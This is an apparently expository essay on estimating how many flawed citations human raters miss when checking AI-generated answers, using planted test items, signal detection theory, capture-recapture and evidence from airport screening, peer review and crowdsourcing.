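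| Detection rate for natural flaws | Share of natural answers that are flawed | Share of approved answers that hide a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 3% |
| 60% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 31% | 22% |
| 20% | 73% | 70% |

The data rule out only combinations with a detection rate below 16%, because at those rates even a queue made up entirely of flawed answers would produce too few flags. Narrowing the table to one row requires assuming that planted and natural flaws are equally hard to catch. Planting 20,000 items instead of 200 wouldn't remove the need for that assumption, because it would only measure the detection rate for planted flaws more precisely.

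Lee and colleagues assume that the chance of each judgment, given whether the answer is really flawed, is the same in the test set as in ordinary work. The *proportion* of flawed answers can differ, which suits planting, since half of the test items here are flawed and presumably far fewer natural answers are. But the difficulty has to match, and there is often no evidence that it does. For instance, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and acknowledges that nobody knows how they compare with naturally occurring errors.

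The estimate also assumes that raters flag clean controls as often as they flag unflawed natural answers. But experts tend to choose controls whose citations are beyond dispute, while many unflawed natural answers have citations that look doubtful. If raters flag 10% of unflawed natural answers instead of 5%, and still catch 60% of the flawed ones, the estimated share of flawed answers falls from 20% to 12%.

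Comparisons over time are especially risky. Suppose the flag rate falls from 16% to 12% between two *checkpoints* (versions of the policy saved at different stages of training). Using the old detection rate, the team would conclude that the share of flawed answers had fallen from 20% to 13%. But if the new checkpoint's flaws are harder to spot and raters now catch only 35% of them, the share has risen to 23%.

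Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind with AI judges. Two judges graded biology answers from two models, and both were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When Fiedler applied one shared pair of error rates to both models, the correction put the model that was judged less accurately 22 or 33 percentage points behind, depending on the judge, when it was actually 5 points ahead. The uncorrected scores also put it behind, but by less. Fiedler advises checking the judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when they differ.

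### Re-weighting by type of flaw

Planted and natural flaws can differ in difficulty just because they have a different mix of types. Suppose the team planted 50 flaws of each of its four types, but an expert review suggests that natural flaws are mostly overstated findings.

| Type of flaw | Planted items caught | Share of natural flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Dead link | 48 of 50 (96%) | 5% |
| Fabricated quotation | 30 of 50 (60%) | 5% |
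| Swapped source | 28 of 50 (56%) | 25% |
| Overstated finding | 14 of 50 (28%) | 65% |

The planted rate is still 120 out of 200. Weighting each type by its share of natural flaws gives 0.05 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% + 0.25 × 56% + 0.65 × 28% = 40%. So the mix of types alone moves the team from the second row of the earlier table to the third. Edwards and colleagues point out more generally that when a test's accuracy depends on some characteristic, the correction has to allow for that characteristic.

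The share of each type among natural flaws shouldn't be estimated only from the flaws raters caught. Overstated findings are 65% of natural flaws but only about 45% of the caught ones, because raters miss so many overstatements. Experts therefore have to check approved answers too. The estimate also depends heavily on the 50 planted overstatements, whose detection rate has a Wilson interval of 17% to 42%. The team would have done better to plant more overstatements and fewer dead links.

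Re-weighting corrects for the mix of error types, but not for how hard the errors within each type are to catch. If the planted overstatements are blatant and the policy's own are subtle, even 40% is too high an estimate.

### An expert-checked sample

The most direct test is to have experts re-check natural answers that raters approved. Among 100 such answers chosen at random, experts would expect to find nine or ten flaws under equal difficulty and about 22 if raters catch 40% of natural flaws. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Re-checking the 320 flagged answers would be less informative, because experts would expect to confirm about 240 flaws in the first case and about 251 in the second, and ordinary disagreement between experts could hide that difference. At the 2023 audit's pace of four minutes per answer, checking 100 approved answers takes less than seven hours. Specialists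 might be slower, but the check is still quick, given that the estimate can more than double if the equal-difficulty assumption is wrong.

The same sample gives a rough detection rate for natural flaws. Finding 22 flaws in 100 approvals implies about 370 misses among all 1,680. If the experts have also confirmed 251 of the flags, raters caught 251 of about 621 flaws, or about 40%. The experts will miss some flaws too, so the true rate could be lower.

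With a larger sample of natural answers, the team can drop the equal-difficulty assumption. In *prediction-powered inference*, experts check a random sample of all answers, both flagged and approved, and the team starts from the share they find flawed. It then adjusts that share if raters flagged the sample more or less often than the full queue. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares estimators of this kind with Rogan-Gladen. In Fiedler's biology case, prediction-powered inference correctly put the first model ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. But experts have to check a new sample for every checkpoint, which is much of the work that planting was meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to plant items continuously and check approved answers from time to time, especially after the policy has changed a lot.

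### Discrimination and the flagging threshold

Raters can also catch more planted flaws by becoming more suspicious of everything, without getting better at recognizing them. *Signal detection theory* separates skill at recognizing flaws from general suspicion.

In a simple model, each answer raises some amount of suspicion in a rater, who flags the answer if the suspicion exceeds a *flagging threshold*. For sound answers, suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For flawed answers, it follows the same curve shifted upward by a distance called *d-prime*, or d′. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the rater is guessing. A larger d′ means better *discrimination* between flawed and sound answers.

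Both quantities can be worked out from the two measured rates. Let *z*(*x*) be the point on the standard bell curve with a share *x* of the area below it. Then

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

and the threshold is −*z*(false-alarm rate). At 60% detection and 5% false alarms, d′ = 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9, and the threshold is 1.64.

Suppose the team announces that raters who miss flaws will lose work, and raters respond by flagging more readily, until the false-alarm rate reaches 15%. The threshold has dropped to 1.04. With d′ still at 1.9, the detection rate rises to about 81%. A team that looked only at detection would think its raters had improved greatly. To reach 81% while keeping false alarms at 5%, the raters would need a d′ of about 2.5. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate doesn't correct for this, since the difference rises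 from 55 to 66 points even though discrimination hasn't changed.

A lower threshold can still be worthwhile. If 20% of the natural answers are flawed, lowering the threshold reduces the share of approved answers that are flawed from 9.5% to about 5.4%, but raters wrongly flag 240 of the 1,600 sound answers instead of 80. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrongly rejected answer does in training.

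A changed threshold also makes the Rogan-Gladen correction inaccurate if the team uses old rates. In this example, the flag rate rises from 16% to 28% while the policy's citations stay the same. The correction gives 42% flawed answers with the old detection and false alarm rates of 60% and 5%, and the correct 20% with the new rates of 81% and 15%. So the team needs to measure detection and false alarms during the same period as the flags it wants to correct.

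D-prime assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which a team can't confirm from a single pair of rates. The team could check by asking raters how confident they are and calculating d′ at several levels of confidence. A single d′ may also hide large differences between types of flaw. With false alarms at 5%, d′ is about 3.4 for the planted dead links and about 1.1 for the overstated findings.

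### Error seeding and capture-recapture

Software engineers worked on much the same problem in the 1970s. They could count the bugs that testers had found but not the ones still in the program. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed *error seeding*, which means adding known bugs to a program and seeing how many the testers find. If they find *s* of *S* seeded bugs and also *n* natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, then *n*/*N* should be about *s*/*S*, where *N* is the total number of natural bugs. So

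$$N = n\,\frac{S}{s}$$

In the citation example, experts confirm 240 of the 320 flags as real flaws. Since raters caught 120 of 200 planted flaws, the estimated total is 240 × 200/120 = 400, the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Mills's version doesn't need clean controls, because experts remove the false alarms, but it relies just as much on the equal-difficulty assumption.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) collected all the numbers this formula requires in *To Err Is Human*. They built an AI checker for mistakes in AI research papers and planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, of which it found 60%. It then flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers, and human reviewers confirmed 83.2% of the 316 flags they checked. Mills's formula would give about 6.5 real mistakes per paper, or nearly 10 if the checker finds only 40% of natural mistakes. Bianchi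 and colleagues don't make this calculation and call their count a conservative estimate, which seems wise given that the 60% detection rate is based on only five papers.

*Capture-recapture* requires no planted flaws at all. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For citations, two groups of raters independently judge the same natural answers, and experts confirm their flags. If the first group catches *n*₁ flaws, the second *n*₂, and both catch *m* of the same ones, then the second group caught a share *m*/*n*₁ of the first group's flaws. Assuming that it caught the same share of all flaws,

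$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If each group catches 240 flaws and 144 of those are caught by both, the estimate is 240 × 240/144 = 400. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a variant called the Chapman estimate, (*n*₁+1)(*n*₂+1)/(*m*+1) − 1, which also works when there is no overlap. It gives almost the same result here.

This method requires that a flaw caught by one group be no more likely to be caught by the other, rather than that planted and natural flaws be equally hard to catch. That is doubtful for citations, since some flaws are easy for everyone. In the case where about 629 natural answers are flawed, in the mix from the re-weighting table, both groups will catch nearly all the dead links and miss most of the overstatements, even if they never communicate. Each catches about 251 flaws, with about 122 in common, so the formula gives roughly 520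 rather than 629. If neither group opens any links, the overlap will be almost complete, and the estimate will barely exceed the number of flaws already caught. The result is therefore probably best treated as a minimum.

Bad matching instead makes the estimate too high. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread one and record a "ghost" animal that they never see again, which inflates the population estimate. A similar error occurs with citations when two raters describe the same flaw differently and it is counted twice. If that reduced the overlap from 144 to 120, the estimate would rise from 400 to 480.

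Engineers have used capture-recapture on software inspections since Stephen Eick and colleagues introduced it there. To test the method, researchers had professionals inspect four requirements documents, each containing 15 to 29 known defects. The defects were real mistakes from when the documents were written or from later stages of development, and the researchers had put them back in. A rating team could likewise save answers with natural citation flaws that experts have confirmed, then return them to the queue as planted items. This would make the equal-difficulty assumption much easier to defend, as long as the saved flaws include ones that raters originally missed.

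## Planted test items in airports, journals and crowdsourcing

Airports, medical journals and crowdsourcing projects hid test items in people's work long before anyone needed to check AI citations. Their experience suggests that such items can be used to distinguish careful workers from careless ones, but that results on them often overstate the share of real flaws workers catch. It also suggests that the number of planted items can change how people work.

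### Fake threats in airport luggage

Airport *screeners* search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Real threats are so rare that airports can learn almost nothing about a screener's detection rate from ordinary work. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the image of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales point out that the principle predates airport screening, as Broadbent discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

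*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adds images of threats to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener inspects the scan again without the added threat; otherwise, staff examine the bag itself. The software records each projected threat as a hit or a miss. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners for their results.

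Buser and colleagues analyzed four years of data from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. They wanted to know how many projected threats it takes to measure one screener. This depends on *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' hit rates that comes from real differences between them, as opposed to luck. They estimated it by randomly splitting each screener's results into two halves and checking how closely the halves agreed. If a test has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

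$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The airport's data followed the formula closely. In the first six months, 93 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is usually enough for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9, which is preferable when a score has consequences for the person, took 357 threats.

By the last six months these numbers had doubled, to 189 and 728. The average hit rate had risen, which left less room for screeners to differ. Screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognize the stored images, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

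A citation rater who judges 500 answers a month, 2% of them with planted flaws, would need about nine months to see 93 flaws. If raters vary about as much as screeners do, a team can measure how often the group catches flaws long before it can fairly judge any one rater.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the usual odds of passing a covert test, or roughly an 85% chance rather than 79%. An older study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, but their own study is much larger. Hit rates were higher on projected threats than in covert tests, so Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats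 will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

One reason is that some projected threats look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport, and about a third looked unrealistic. A bomb might pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, an unlikely place for a terrorist to hide it.

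These visible mistakes mattered less than the choice of bag. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had another 83 screeners search the same images. They estimate that removing threats at odd angles would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. A team that plants citations should therefore consider both which answers it alters and how well it hides the edits. A bad citation in a two-sentence answer with one link is probably much easier to catch than the same citation in a long answer with thirty links.

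The airport data have no false-alarm rate because the software recorded only the total number of stops, which included justified stops for oversized liquids and for electronics that passengers should have taken out. A rating team can avoid this gap by including clean controls, which are citations already known to be correct.

### Why people miss rare targets

Airports project images of threats into X-ray scans partly so that screeners see threats more often, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

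The effect can be even larger for very rare items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a luggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

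An early objection was that people pressed "no target" too quickly out of habit. Chen and Howe (2016) review the evidence in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in easy searches but not in hard ones, so hasty button-pressing can't be the whole explanation.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) is the closest study to planting citations in a live queue. Over nine months, 50 mammograms with real cancers and 50 normal ones were slipped into the regular work of radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

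False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the miss and false-alarm rates give a d′ (a measure of discrimination) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. If only the flagging threshold had differed, misses would have risen from 12% in the session to about 17% in the clinic, so most of the increase would come from poorer discrimination. But this calculation is based on 50 cancers and pools several radiologists. The radiologists also knew that the later session was a study, which may have changed how they read.

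Laboratory studies suggest instead that rarity mainly raises people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, thresholds were higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Discrimination changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. The true shift in threshold may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weaker results went unpublished.

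However, comparing d′ between a queue with many flaws and one with few can be misleading. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) also found that rarity shifted airport screeners' threshold, but ordinary d′ described their performance poorly, and a measure that lets suspicion vary more for bags with threats than for bags without them worked better. If citation raters are similar, lowering their threshold until false alarms rise from 5% to 15% would raise detection from 60% to about 73%, rather than the 81% expected under the equal-width model. Their d′ would fall from 1.9 to about 1.65, even though their skill hadn't changed.

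### How planting density changes the detection rate

Raising the threshold when flaws are rare is often sensible. Suppose that a share *p* of the answers in a queue are flawed and that a rater wants to be right as often as possible. In the bell-curve model, a suspicion level of *x* is $e^{d'x-d'^2/2}$ times as likely for a flawed answer as for a sound one. Multiplying this by *p*/(1−*p*), the odds of a flaw before looking, gives the odds after looking. The rater should flag the answer if those odds are above 1, which happens when

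$$x>\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The second term grows as flaws become rarer. The table shows the detection rate for raters who follow this rule with a d′ of 1.9 when planted flaws make up 2% or 20% of the queue.

| Natural answers that are flawed | Total flawed, with 2% planted | Detection rate | Total flawed, with 20% planted | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 19% | 21% | 60% |
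| 5% | 7% | 34% | 24% | 63% |
| 20% | 22% | 61% | 36% | 74% |
| 50% | 51% | 83% | 60% | 88% |

If natural flaws are rare, planting more bad citations triples the detection rate without making raters any better at recognizing them. If flaws are already common, as many audits of AI answers suggest, planting more has a much smaller effect. Mitroff thinks people adjust to how often each type of item appears, so raters could still miss fabricated citations if that type is rare.

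Real raters won't follow the formula exactly, because they know only about the flaws they notice. Someone who never opens links may think bad citations are rare however many there are. Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds shifted much more when they learned after every judgment whether they had been right, as airport screeners do whenever they press the button. Raters usually wouldn't get that feedback on planted items.

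Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories, one at a time. When one category became rarer and nobody told people how they were doing, they began putting borderline items in it that they would have left out before. Deciding whether a source supports a claim is partly a sorting task like this. If a new checkpoint makes fewer bad citations, raters might start flagging slight overstatements they used to accept.

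Planted items can also change what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students look for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding 50 test images with known targets to 150 ordinary images raised detection of targets in the ordinary images from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. But in another experiment, where every test image contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Similarly, if all the planted citations are dead links, raters might learn to click links but not to read the sources.

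Chen and Howe found less benefit. They added images with targets, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and told people they were doing so. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people caught more of the ordinary targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling images with targets from those without. With either result, a rating team's detection rate applies to raters working with planted items, who may catch fewer flaws once the planting stops.

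All these experiments involve looking at a picture, whereas a citation rater has to open a source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. People in Chen and Howe's first experiment took about 14 to 23 seconds on average to decide that a target was absent. The trained workers in the 2023 citation audit needed about four minutes per answer. Because checking a citation takes so much longer, the rarity of bad citations may affect rating mainly by making raters less willing to start checking.

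A team could test this by recording clicks, which would separate raters who never opened a citation's link from those who opened it and missed the problem. Becker and colleagues used eye tracking to make a similar distinction between targets people never looked at and targets they looked at but didn't recognize. The test images mainly reduced misses where people never looked at the target. The team could randomly assign some raters to a queue with 2% planted flaws and others to one with 20%, then compare clicks, detection and false alarms. Telling a 60% detection rate from a 50% one would take 390 planted judgments per group, which means collecting 19,500 answers in the 2% group but only 1,950 in the 20% group.

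### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Peer review is a better comparison in one respect, since reviewers have to read and reason. In a 1998 study, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers an invented manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers didn't realize that the results failed to support the conclusions. This is much like missing a citation that doesn't support its claim, except that the reviewers had the claim and the evidence in the same document, while a citation rater also has to open the source.

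In 2008, Schroter and colleagues published a larger study with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, they added nine major and five minor errors to three papers, each of which was reviewed by between 418 and 522 people. On average, reviewers reported about 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* adds that in studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

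These figures probably understate what reviewers noticed. A reviewer who finds two fatal errors may recommend rejection without listing the other seven. Planting one flaw per answer avoids this problem, though a rater may still mark an answer down for something else and stop there.

Reviewers also differed in how many errors they found. For the paper with an average of 2.58 errors found, the standard deviation was 1.9, compared with the roughly 1.4 expected if every reviewer had the same independent chance of finding each error. In the design-effect formula, the extra spread corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between one reviewer's results on different errors. The correlation could be different for citation raters, but this is some evidence that the 0.1 in the earlier example is realistic.

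Training has had limited success in improving peer review. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports mixed results from trials of ways to improve reviewing, and *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* says that training and mentoring have had little effect. According to *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, short courses improved ratings of review quality only briefly or not at all. It suggests that longer courses might work better, and that test manuscripts could measure how well reviewers identify problems. A rating team that gives a one-hour lesson on citations would need to measure detection again some weeks later to know whether the lesson had worked.

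*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* planted ten errors in each of five published papers by breaking standard reporting guidelines. This is a convenient way to make an answer key, because each error breaks a written rule. A team could do the same with its own citation guidelines, although this would leave out flaws that the guidelines don't cover.

### Hidden test questions in crowdsourcing

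Crowdsourcing projects hide questions with known answers, called *gold questions*, among workers' paid tasks. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) describes a typical setup. Workers first had to pass a quiz of only gold questions. Every later set of tasks contained one gold question, and a worker who got it wrong lost the pay for the whole set. Some gold questions had the answer "yes" and others "no", so nobody could pass by always giving the same answer. The usual advice was to make 10% to 20% of the questions gold.

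*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports another rule of thumb, which is to set the number of gold questions each worker sees to the square root of the number of judgments they make. A rater who judges 400 answers would then see 20 test items. If they caught 12 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from 39% to 78%. Twenty items are therefore enough to identify someone who hardly checks anything, but too few to rank ordinary raters.

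Projects often use gold questions to decide whose work to keep, so workers have a strong reason to recognize them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers pay more attention to gold questions they recognize, which makes the questions useless as a check. To keep the pool of gold questions large, a project can generate new ones automatically by altering data that people have already labeled, with a person auditing the changes, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes.

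*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) shows how badly results can be distorted when workers recognize the test items. Workers compared videos at several levels of compression, and a score of 0 meant they saw no difference. At one level where theory predicts no visible loss, the average score was −1.6 without gold questions and −1.9 with the original ones, so those questions had not helped. A follow-up with 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies suggested that some were getting the answers from information stored in the video files. The researchers then made gold questions whose files did not reveal the answers. Using these, they rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the average score moved to −0.09.

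Raters could recognize citation tests in the same way. If they see an edited, stored copy of a source only when an answer is planted, they can identify the test by its unusual web address, so the team would have to show stored copies for ordinary answers too. The video researchers also used a second hidden set of gold questions to check the workers who had passed the first, and those workers answered 97.5% correctly. A rating team can likewise use one set of planted items to make decisions about individual raters and another, with no consequences for anyone, to measure the detection rate.

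Raters' recognition of even a modest share of planted flaws as tests can bias the estimates. Suppose raters catch 60% of planted flaws, including all of the 25% they recognize as tests. Their detection rate on the rest is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 47%. If that is also their rate for natural flaws, the estimated share of flawed answers in the running example rises from 20% to 26%, and the share of approved answers that contain a flaw rises from 9.5% to about 17%.

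Raters are less likely to recognize planted items when there are fewer of them. In the hospital study by Evans and colleagues, each radiologist saw about eight planted cases over nine months, and none reported recognizing one while reading it. But planting so few cases yielded only 100 judgments from 14 radiologists, too few to assess any one of them reliably. A team that needs results sooner can plant items more often and, at the end of the project, ask raters to pick out the planted ones from a mix of planted and ordinary flawed answers. If they do no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain the detection rate.

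## Experiments on unaided raters, and the effect of time

A few experiments are closer to citation rating than luggage screening or peer review is, because participants saw AI answers with known flaws. Most measured how much people trusted an answer or whether they agreed with it, rather than how often they flagged a bad citation. The results suggest that people seldom open the sources, which also limits how much extra time can help.

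### False claims with bad sources

In the crowdsourcing study by Łajewska and colleagues, 96 workers each rated ten answers, some of which contained planted errors. For a question about where to combine hiking with Malbec wine, the correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina. The flawed answer recommended Penedès in Catalonia and linked to a real page about wine tours there, although the region doesn't produce Malbec.

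Workers rated on four-point scales how correct each answer was and how confident they were in it. Adding a link made no detectable difference to either rating (p = 0.66 and p = 0.76). Because the study never paired a true claim with an invalid source, these tests compare only answers with any link to answers with none. A further test found no sign that a valid link helped a true claim more than an invalid link helped a false one.

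Łajewska and colleagues write that nothing they varied in these answers had a significant effect on the ratings. Yet their table gives p = 0.014 for the effect of a claim's truth on how correct workers thought it was, which is below their significance threshold of 0.05. This could be a misprint, or the effect could be real but too small to matter. With 960 ratings, a p-value of 0.014 corresponds to about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, and their threshold for a "small" effect is 1%. In either case, workers barely distinguished false claims from true ones.

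The workers' comments give a rough estimate of how often they noticed the invalid sources. Of the 960 ratings, 240 were of answers with an invalid source, and only 11 comments mentioned one. So workers named the problem at most 5% of the time. The comment box was for explaining their satisfaction with the answer, so some may have noticed an invalid source without mentioning it. Still, that is very low for errors that Łajewska and colleagues describe as easily detectable. The invalid sources included both broken links and pages that didn't support the claim, and the study doesn't report results for each kind separately.

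Workers who said they knew a topic well were no better than other workers at telling true answers from false ones. In a companion study, though, 27 workers noticed when an answer presented only one side of a debate. The rating scales could therefore detect a flaw visible in the answer itself, even with far fewer workers. Noticing a bad source usually requires looking outside the answer, and the workers had about two and a half paid minutes per answer.

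### Random links and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, came closer to testing a bad citation on its own. They had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned each person to see answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some people, the links came from earlier participants' questions and had nothing to do with the answer. These are planted citations much like the swapped source in the caffeine example. ChatGPT wrote the claims, and presumably most were true, so the study includes true claims with bad citations, the combination that Łajewska and colleagues left out.

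Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, and they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the result remains significant. If the correlation is 0.3, which is plausible for something as personal as trust, the design effect is 3.7 and the p-value rises to about 0.06.

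A trust score also can't be converted into a detection rate. Suppose that random links lower average trust from 8 to 7.5. Everyone might have felt slightly uneasy, but not enough to flag the answer, which would make the detection rate 0%. Or one person in ten might have seen that the link was irrelevant and taken five points off, which would make it 10%. To tell these cases apart, a team has to ask raters to judge each answer and compare their judgments with the answer key.

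Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, and people chose when to do it. Some probably checked because they already doubted the answer, as Ding and colleagues expected, so the result doesn't show that checking a citation lowers trust.

### Wrong answers with useful sources

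Citations can also help people reject a wrong answer. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions, each with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were deliberately wrong. Half came with an explanation, and half came with links to three real web pages with mostly accurate information. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants who checked the linked population figures could have seen that the true share is about half.

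A wrong answer with such links is a false claim with citations that don't support it. People had to judge the claim rather than the citation, but rejecting a wrong answer can still count as a hit, and rejecting a right one as a false alarm.

| What Theta's answer included | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither explanation nor sources | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
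| Sources only | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

Without sources, d′ was negative, meaning that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Adding sources made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. They had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious, but they still did only slightly better than guessing.

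The last row is the most relevant to rating, since AI answers usually include explanations. Even with accurate sources one click away, people rejected only 23% of the wrong answers. They also felt more confident when an answer had sources, whether or not the answer was right.

These results don't contradict those of Łajewska and colleagues or Ding and colleagues. Kim and colleagues' sources contained the information needed, so people could settle the question by opening one. A reader who opens an irrelevant source can see that the citation is bad, but can't learn from it whether the claim is true. Raters may therefore find such a planted citation harder to act on, especially if they think their job is to judge the claim.

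### People who don't open the source

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 people never clicked a source, and 45 clicked one in all four tasks that offered sources. Overall, people clicked in about 26% of the tasks where they could.

People who clicked on the sources did better than people who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked rejected 37.0% of wrong answers and 18.3% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.57. Those who didn't click rejected 24.2% of wrong answers and 25.2% of right ones, so they weren't telling right from wrong. Even those who clicked still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They had also chosen to click, so they may have been more careful in other ways.

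Ding and colleagues recorded even less checking. Of the 1,976 answers with citations, people moved the mouse over a citation in 193, or about 10%. More people checked when there were five citations, perhaps because they had more chances to.

Even people with expertise don't open every source. For *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Venkit, Laban and colleagues watched 21 people who had or were working toward a PhD use an AI search engine and Google to ask technical questions in their own fields and questions about public debates. They clicked an average of about one source per question with the AI engines, compared with almost four on Google. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because Google's results are mainly links, while the AI engines displayed only about four sources per answer. But one participant described noting that a source was there without verifying it.

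People also checked more sources when a question went against their own opinion. On debate topics such as whether zoos should exist, they clicked an average of 1.72 sources when the question was worded against their view and 0.48 when it was worded in favor of it. Raters may behave the same way, so a team that plants bad citations mainly in answers raters are likely to disagree with could overestimate how often they catch bad citations in answers they agree with.

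All 21 participants complained of citations that didn't support the text. No one had planted these flaws. In one case the statement was true but the participant couldn't find it in the source. Participants probably looked more closely than raters working through a queue alone, because the sessions lasted 90 minutes and they described their thoughts aloud to a researcher.

### The steps of a check

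Checking a citation takes several steps, and each kind of flaw shows up at a different step. The table shows these steps for a rater checking the claim about Okafor's caffeine trial.

| Step | What the rater does | Flaw that can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees whether the sentence has a citation | Missing citation |
| Open | Clicks the link or looks up the reference | Dead link or invented paper |
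| Find | Searches the paper for the finding or quotation | Swapped source or fabricated quotation |
| Compare | Reads the passage against the claim's exact wording | Overstated finding |
| Decide | Judges whether the problem is serious enough to flag | None, but the rater may dismiss a flaw found earlier |

A rater can fail at any of these steps, and the losses multiply. Suppose that raters open half of the links and flag 90% of the flaws they notice. They then catch 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of dead links. For an overstated finding, suppose they also find the relevant passage 80% of the time after opening the paper, and notice the overstatement in half of those cases. The detection rate is then

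$$0.5\times0.8\times0.5\times0.9=18\%$$

Teaching raters to read more carefully might raise the comparison step from 50% to 75%, which would raise detection to 27%. Displaying the source beside the answer, so that raters don't have to click, would raise detection to 36% if they read these sources as carefully as the ones they now choose to open. But they may skim sources they didn't choose to open.

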